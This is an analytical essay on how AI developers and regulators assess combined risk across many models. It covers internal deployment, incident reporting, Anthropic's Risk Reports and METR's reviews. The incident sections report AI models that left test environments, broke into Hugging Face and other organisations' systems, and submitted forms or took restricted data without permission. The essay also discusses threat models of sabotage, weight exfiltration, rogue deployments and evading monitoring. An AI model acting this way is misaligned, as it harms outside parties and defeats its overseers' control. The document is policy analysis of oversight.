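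Correcting this requires a correlation for every pair of inputs, and Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating them all could introduce more uncertainty than it removes. A network can also become unwieldy, because an event that depends on ten yes-or-no factors has 1,024 combinations to consider.

Risk models may also leave out much of the danger because researchers can analyse only some of the possible scenarios. The workshop participants suggested that many current results are lower bounds. A lower bound can't show that a developer's total risk is below a limit, since an estimate of "at least 0.3%" doesn't prove that the risk is less than 0.5%. Researchers also can't check their estimates against past catastrophes, because the events they are trying to predict have not happened.

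These models are easier to defend as a way to compare safety measures than as a way to estimate total damage. The workshop participants recommended building several and comparing the results. Two models might disagree widely about the total damage but agree that improving a shared filter would reduce it more than any other measure. The developer could then improve the filter without trusting either total.

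### How would a developer decide that the total is acceptable?

Even with better estimates, the developer would still have to decide how much total risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set criteria for individual risks, while criteria for total risk are often missing or only implied. They list how to choose criteria for total risk as an open problem. They discuss the different risks of one AI system, but the problem is at least as difficult for several models.

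One option is to limit the chance of any severe event. This limit is easy to understand, but the invented developer could meet it by making all five models depend on one filter. A limit on expected harm would account for the extra damage from simultaneous failures, if someone could estimate it, but would treat a small, frequent harm as equal to a rare catastrophe with the same average harm. A limit on the worst plausible event would address the shared filter directly but ignore smaller harms that accumulate steadily. A developer would probably need at least two of these limits.

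It would also have to decide whether good results can make up for bad ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries under which a new risk can be acceptable if the organisation has reduced another risk by at least as much. This seems reasonable when the same people face both risks and the harms are similar. It is much less convincing if a developer uses a lower risk of fraud to justify a higher risk of a pandemic. The opposite approach is to treat the total as unacceptable whenever any single risk is. This is a sound minimum rule, but it doesn't help decide whether the total is acceptable when five models have each passed.

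An absolute limit would also catch the gradual increases that marginal-risk comparisons can miss. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, every step looks small, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

Finally, the Code lets developers choose what level of risk is acceptable, whereas in US aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. The hypothetical developer could therefore adopt a limit on the chance of any severe event, move all five models onto one filter, and truthfully report that it had reduced its total risk from 1.0% to 0.2%.

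## How is the risk from AI used inside the company captured?

An insurer's ORSA routinely covers internal operations, such as its claims software. The EU's rules for AI developers centre on models that developers put on the market and are much less clear about models that only a developer's own staff use.

### Why internal use matters

Developers usually run their strongest models internally for weeks or months before outsiders can use them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release.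 Companies may also hold back models that speed up AI research to avoid helping competitors.

Some of these models help build their successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. It also cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

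A model used inside the company may need access to the company's code, training systems, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public ones. A mistake or deliberate misuse could therefore do more damage than it would in a customer's chat, and fewer outsiders could notice it.

Internal use is also a likely source of problems that affect several products at once, because one unreleased model may write their training data and help design their tests.

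### What the Code catches

Under the Code, a developer must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. The developer runs lighter tests at stages it chooses and a full assessment before release.

The Code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use", and developers must describe in the Model Report any work the model does on other models. Delaney and colleagues also point out that the Code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and that it requires developers to protect themselves against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

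The weakness of the Model Report is that it is due only when the developer places the model on the market. Suppose a developer's staff use a new model for two months to write the code that trains its successor, and the developer then releases the new model. The Model Report should describe that use, but the AI Office receives the report only after the two months are over. If the developer never releases the model, the Office may learn of it only from reports on other models.

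### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

It is also uncertain whether the AI Act applies to these models at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

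Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, meaning it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only at that point, so a company could run a dangerous model internally for a year without any obligation to the AI Office. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since lawmakers did not want researchers to complete regulatory paperwork for every experiment when most experiments never affect anyone outside the laboratory.

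Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the other side and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Several parts of the Act support this view, though each has a weakness:

- Article 55 covers risks from the development of models as well as from their sale and use. But a developer could assess those risks at the time of release.
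- The exemption ends when a developer puts its technology into service, which can include supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. But the Act defines this term for AI systems, meaning products built on models, while the systemic-risk duties attach to models. Many of the staff concerned also work in California.
- The preamble exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law and cannot create duties by itself.
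- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers had planned trials in mind, and a laboratory test that reaches real companies by accident is a different thing.

The exemption is most convincing for a new model in a closed test. It is much less convincing for a model that has been writing the software behind the company's products for months, because the developer is using that model as a tool, not just studying it.

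The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as one model. If a developer already sells one version in the EU, an unreleased version from the same run is therefore arguably part of a model that is on the market, and the duties would apply to it. This argument would not cover an equally dangerous model from a new run.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. It attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. The AI Act may not cover such models.

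OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that it saw models leaving the test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A rule requiring developers to reassess internal risk after such a sign would have given OpenAI several weeks to act before the Hugging Face breach.

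Anthropic found similar cases when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations in all four. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. This is fairly reassuring, because the wider search found the four known incidents again, but Claude could have overlooked the same kinds of problem in every transcript it reviewed.

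Anthropic did not notice the January incident for about seven months, so a quarterly report on internal risk during that time would not have mentioned it.

All four incidents also had a common cause: the same configuration error had left the models connected to the internet during tests built by one outside partner. A supplier's mistake that affects several Claude models has no obvious place in an assessment of one model at a time, but it does have one in a group ORSA, because an insurer has to consider the service companies its businesses depend on.

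In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and obtained data that the website's owner had restricted. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

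### Did the developers have to report these incidents?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident, named after a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites confirmation from a Commission spokesperson. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

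GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California's officials decided the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising, since most of the incidents that California's law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

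The Commission's AI Office has nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

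In early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Its spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed in October that the Act covers the incidents, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

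The investigations into whether two companies broke the rules could therefore affect other developers too. If the Commission's view prevails, every developer would have reason to assess the risks of internal research as they arise. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will depend largely on what developers choose to tell it before a release.

### Regular summaries in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its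 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Delaney and colleagues note that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical text. The Act's oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which succeeded the insurance department that came across AIG's securities lending.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories that have a model with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
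| When they report on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | In the Model Report, when the model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

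The American laws handle timing better than the Code does. The state would hear about a model several times if it stayed inside the company for a year, and the laws would still cover a model that the developer never releases. The laws also refer to internal use of the developer's "models", in the plural, so one summary could cover all of them.

But neither state sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer has to describe its practices and follow its own plan. It can also propose a schedule longer than three months and decide most of what goes into a summary. A company could send a page on each internal model without considering what would happen if the same monitoring system failed for all of them. The summaries also cover only the risks from internal use, so nobody has to combine these with the risks from models on the market.

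The computing threshold is another limitation, because a developer that trains a very capable model efficiently may stay below it. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing power used for later rounds of training as well as the original run.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's flexible approach. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so a government should first make companies produce evidence about risk and give public bodies the means to check it. The report also warns that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and obtain enough information on serious incidents. Otherwise, the state would be in much the same position as AIG's group supervisor, which had little more than the company's own account of the swaps.

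### What Britain is considering

The UK has no equivalent law, but the 2026 incidents have shifted its attention towards what happens before release. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to work with developers on better practices that could later become formal technical standards, but it does not seek to make them compulsory.

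In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified a wider set of ten gaps in the rules for frontier AI. One concerns controls on internal deployment and training, together with containment that the authorities can enforce. Others concern mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of companies' safety claims and a power to stop dangerous activity.

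A legal duty to contain models and voluntary containment practices could complement each other. The duty would have little effect until engineers agreed on what good containment is, which is the kind of question AISI wants to answer. But voluntary practices only work if companies follow them under pressure, and OpenAI let its evaluation continue after it had seen models leave the test environment.

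### What an internal-use report could contain

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues published the most detailed proposal. They designed a single report that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. The report covers both models that misbehave on their own initiative and people inside the company who misuse or steal a model. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, use a model to cause a catastrophe, or copy a model's weights outside the developer's control.

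For each source, the developer has to consider means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. The table gives examples of the evidence.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that misbehaves | Its skill at research, software and hacking, and whether it can act without anyone noticing | How it behaves when it appears to be unwatched, and any past misbehaviour | What the company lets it do, and how well monitoring works when testers try to defeat it |
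| A person inside the company | How much more the model helps with dangerous tasks than public models do | Staff vetting and records of security violations | Who has access, and what the company logs |

The developer uses this evidence to argue that its internal use is acceptably safe, and it must also present the best counterarguments. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, so a developer that relies on its model being too weak to cause harm will eventually need a different argument.

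A developer would not need to send a full update for every change. If its staff started using a new model without safety filters, and that model was riskier than anything the company had released, the developer would have 14 days to send a full update. If it then fixed a bug in one of the model's tools, it could report the fix in its next quarterly report. Quarterly reports are needed because many small changes can together make an internal system much riskier, even if none would justify an update alone.

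The section on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the company's defences could help someone get round them.

Charnock and colleagues propose similar disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several of their questions concern the company more than any one model, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 80% to 10% in a year, the company's exposure to its own models would have grown considerably, even if every model had passed its tests.

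They also define a model as internal by the work it does, so a model sold to the public still counts if it writes training code or runs safety tests. Delaney and colleagues instead concentrate on systems riskier than anything the developer has released. Defining internal models by their work fits a whole-firm assessment better, because a fault in widely used internal software matters whether or not customers can buy the same model.

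Both proposals would give regulators much more information than they get now, but Delaney and colleagues' report would leave three gaps in an estimate of aggregate risk.

The assessment focuses on the riskiest internal model. If the developer uses several similar models, it can report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others. This keeps the work manageable, but it could hide that all of the models depend on one monitoring system.

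It also measures internal risk relative to AI that is already public, so total risk could keep growing, as it can under the marginal-risk clauses in some Frameworks.

The last gap is ordinary error. Delaney and colleagues deliberately leave out failures in which a model gets a task wrong, so that they can concentrate on intentional harm. If the unreleased model that maintains the filter shared by three products disabled that filter through a careless coding mistake, all three products would be just as exposed as if it had sabotaged the filter, but their report would only have to cover the sabotage.

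## Do any AI developers already assess their risk as a whole?

Anthropic comes closest to assessing its risk as a whole. Since February 2026 it has published Risk Reports, each covering all its public models and its most dangerous internal ones. In the August 2026 report, it disclosed that a setting had switched off a safeguard for tens of thousands of contractors for eleven months. But Anthropic rates each threat separately, considers only catastrophic risks and sets the rules for the reports itself.

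### What developers promise in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the company-wide safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. They based their 65 weighted criteria on standards from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores is published with reasons and quotations from the framework, so a company that disagrees can check it.

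The twelve companies scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors. Even then, it would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

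All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This is a problem for aggregate risk because a total is useful only if there is something to compare it with. An insurer can compare its total with its own funds and its SCR. A developer that has not stated a risk limit for one model has no starting point for setting a limit for several models together.

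None of the study's headline findings concerns several models together.

Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their score for Anthropic is also out of date, because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and published its first Risk Report that month.

### Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company as of a fixed date, no more than 30 days before publication, and has to cover:

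- every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly;
- any internal model that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those in an earlier report.

Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An internal model always counts if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic describes what tests showed about each model's abilities and behaviour, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. It then analyses the remaining risk from each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also report noteworthy cases where its practice departed from what it described last time.

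The fixed date makes a Risk Report resemble an ORSA more than it does a Model Report. An insurer assesses whatever business is on its books, and Anthropic likewise has to include a powerful internal model it never plans to sell. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, objects that the schedule doesn't follow model releases. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days after it finds that an internal model is significantly more dangerous.

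The rule for internal models leaves a gap because it compares each model individually with those in earlier reports. Suppose Anthropic's staff use six unreleased models, each slightly less dangerous than one in the last report, and none does large-scale autonomous research. The next report could omit all six, although together they might have access to far more of the company's systems than the earlier model did.

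The policy also doesn't define "overall risk assessment", so the phrase is open to the same dispute as "overall systemic risk" in the Code. "Overall" might only mean all the threats from one model, because Anthropic assesses risk "with respect to each in-scope model", grouping similar models to avoid repetition. But a Risk Report covers the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions" on a given date, which makes the company-wide reading stronger here than in the Code.

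### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic distinguishes between the absolute and marginal risk from its models. Absolute risk is the harm the models could still do with Anthropic's safeguards in place. Marginal risk takes into account the danger that other companies' models already create.

Suppose three companies each sell a model that would help the same ten criminal groups. Each company's absolute risk is ten groups, but its marginal risk is zero because the groups would switch to a competitor if it withdrew its model. All three could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while all ten groups got help.

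A company could report the marginal or absolute risk of a single model or of everything it does, so readers can't tell from either term how much a figure covers.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

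The developer must still analyse the absolute risk from each threat, and acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is small. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public.

Requiring the absolute figure is right for adding up risk, because the marginal figures in the example above sum to zero. But the policy change also allows Anthropic to report a high absolute risk and carry on. An insurer that fell below its SCR could not defend itself by saying that its competitors had even less capital.

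### What the August 2026 report covers

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The report describes the company as of 15 July, and this 30-day gap is the longest the policy allows. The report therefore did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released on 24 July, three weeks before publication. That probably mattered little, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model.

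*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide to the report's argument, lists three threats that the report covers. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. The second is automated research and development, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The third is chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's policy divides into known and new kinds.

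In the section on misalignment, Anthropic focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 as two configurations of one underlying model in a system card, its report on a particular release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Model 2 would therefore never get a Model Report, and the public might know nothing about it without the Risk Report.

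Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low consists of eight claims. The main steps are roughly these:

1. The models probably lack the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. A severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and one that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
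4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's safeguards would have some chance of stopping it, and usually a good one.

Some of this evidence applies to many models. Anthropic supports the third step partly with its experience of earlier Claude models. If its tests have always missed a certain flaw, that experience is misleading for the whole family. The fourth step relies on company-wide defences, including automated monitoring of internal use, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. A fault in the monitoring would weaken the argument for every model that staff use. On this one threat, the report does much of what a whole-firm assessment should do, because readers can see which defences the models share.

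After nearly 60 pages on misalignment, Anthropic covers its weaker models, all those other than Mythos 5 and Model 2, in about a page. That is sensible if danger depends mainly on how capable the strongest model is, but less so if it also depends on how many models have access to important systems or how they work together. Delaney and colleagues' proposal for internal-use reports has the same weakness.

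### Which ratings changed

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to The Next Web, the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published its own disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating to reflect uncertainty.

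Timing explains the change in assessed risk between the single-model documents and the company-wide report in August at least as well as the report's wider scope does. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", and it repeated "very low" for Fable 5 when it released Opus 5 on 24 July. The incidents became public after those documents but before the August report.

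For automated R&D, the August rating was also "low". Sources disagree on whether this was a change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to a February rating of "very low", while *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes the rating as staying at "low" with less conviction behind it. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

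Confidence is lower because Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, and the company's clearest tests have become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds between the two reports. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people make them. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording is more specific, and there may be good reasons for it. But a company that can redefine its thresholds can stay below them while its models become more dangerous, so readers have to compare the definitions in each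 report as well as the ratings.

### Eleven months without a filter

The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons changed because of a mistake. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025 until April 2026.

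A setting intended only for internal use switched off the platforms' filters. It also switched off the records of flagged conversations, so the staff who normally review them had nothing to review. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to keep out the kind of person the filters are meant to stop.

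To find out whether anyone had exploited the mistake, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately attack a model. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 conversations from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. This is fairly good evidence that the mistake did little harm, provided that Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations.

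Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also believes there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A review of one model would probably not have found the gap. A tester who asked the public version of Claude for weapons advice would have met a working filter and could have described it accurately. Finding the gap required listing every route by which people reach the models and checking the filter on each. The Code pushes developers toward such checks, since its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A thorough Model Report might therefore have found the problem for one model, but someone would have had to compare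 several reports to see that one setting had affected all the models.

Yet a wide scope helps only if the assessor knows what falls within it, and Anthropic's first company-wide report missed the gap too. Anthropic listed all its Claude models in an appendix, but it had no equally complete list of the ways people could use them. Most European insurers likewise neglected climate scenarios in their ORSAs until EIOPA gave them practical guidance.

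An outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody obtained model weights or customer data. An insurer would recognise both failures as outsourcing risks, which belong in a group ORSA.

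### Who checks Anthropic's account?

The August report is largely Anthropic's account of itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His approval depends on Anthropic not having left out the most alarming information, which readers of the public version cannot check.

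Outsiders have examined parts of the report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR as questioning the Risk Report's methodology. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can test whether its argument is coherent, but they would not find a missing filter that the company itself had overlooked.

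For METR's next review, which covered automated R&D, Anthropic gave it much better access, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

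The public cannot see much of the evidence behind that judgement. METR explains in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But METR could disclose that the redactions existed and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

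Access to additional information also mattered in METR's review of the February report. METR agreed with the "very low" rating for automated R&D, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its reviewers had also read five passages missing from the public version and received the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes reviewing a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record, but criticised one part as too reassuring and said Anthropic should have published some version of an incident it had redacted completely. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. As the review acknowledged, a model that may be misaligned is a questionable judge of its own alignment.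 The exercise was still useful because the model could compare the draft with internal records that METR's October reviewers never saw.

Anthropic's policy requires external review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D and Anthropic has made significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also demand a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

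### How far is a Risk Report from an ORSA?

An insurer cannot change the legal requirements for its ORSA, while Anthropic can change its own rules at any time. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes since the first Risk Report affected the rules for the reports, including their coverage dates, redactions and review. Frequent revision is reasonable for a new kind of document, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes. But no regulator has to approve the changes, and the company could stop publishing the reports.

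The reports are also narrow, because Anthropic's policy concerns only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The Risk Report covers three threats, and it gives no section of its own to large-scale cyberattacks or to harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that every Model Report must cover. A Risk Report therefore covers more models than a Model Report but fewer kinds of harm. If ten Claude models each made fraud slightly easier, the combined losses could be large without counting as a catastrophe.

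Anthropic's assessment differs most from an ORSA in how it combines results. An ORSA produces one figure for the risks an insurer can quantify. Anthropic's policy requires an overall assessment but gives no method for reaching one, and the August ratings describe each threat separately, in words. If, for illustration, "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, three unrelated threats rated low would together carry a risk of about 3%, and the policy doesn't establish whether 3% is still low.

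The threats are also related. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could cause all the other threats to develop very quickly. An insurer would call these risks positively correlated. If automated research sped up sharply, the ratings for weapons and misalignment could become too optimistic at the same time, and the tests behind them would be out of date. Anthropic could examine this without a formula by describing a year in which research doubled in speed and working out what would happen to its other ratings.

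### Other developers

The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is one outlet's judgement, and other companies may still look beyond a single model. The developers that Stelling and colleagues scored all have company-wide frameworks, though these describe methods, not results. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also covered other harm its models had done to outsiders, which makes it company-wide but limited to past incidents. Large developers also report to California on internal use under SB 53.

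The best evidence covering several companies comes from an outside evaluator, METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also received unpublished information about how the companies used these models.

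In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. The pilot covered one month and one kind of threat, so it was much narrower than an ORSA. But it assessed how a company's models, monitoring and internal use fit together, and four competitors were willing to give METR the information it needed.

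## What would a whole-firm assessment of an AI developer contain, and who should have to write one?

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports by choice, and METR could assess four companies only because they agreed to it. A law requiring whole-company assessments would have to specify which companies it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The argument is strong for companies with many models, but a duty on the company works better as an addition to model-by-model duties than as a replacement. The paper also leaves open what developers would have to do. They could be required to write an assessment like the ORSA, parts of which would be useful long before anyone can reliably quantify a developer's total risk.

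### The case for regulating companies

A law on AI models must define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this test was already failing in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, which gives better answers when it has longer to work on a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, it outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding.

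*Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same weakness in current rules, because none of the thresholds it compares accounts for the computing power a model uses after training. It also cites four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

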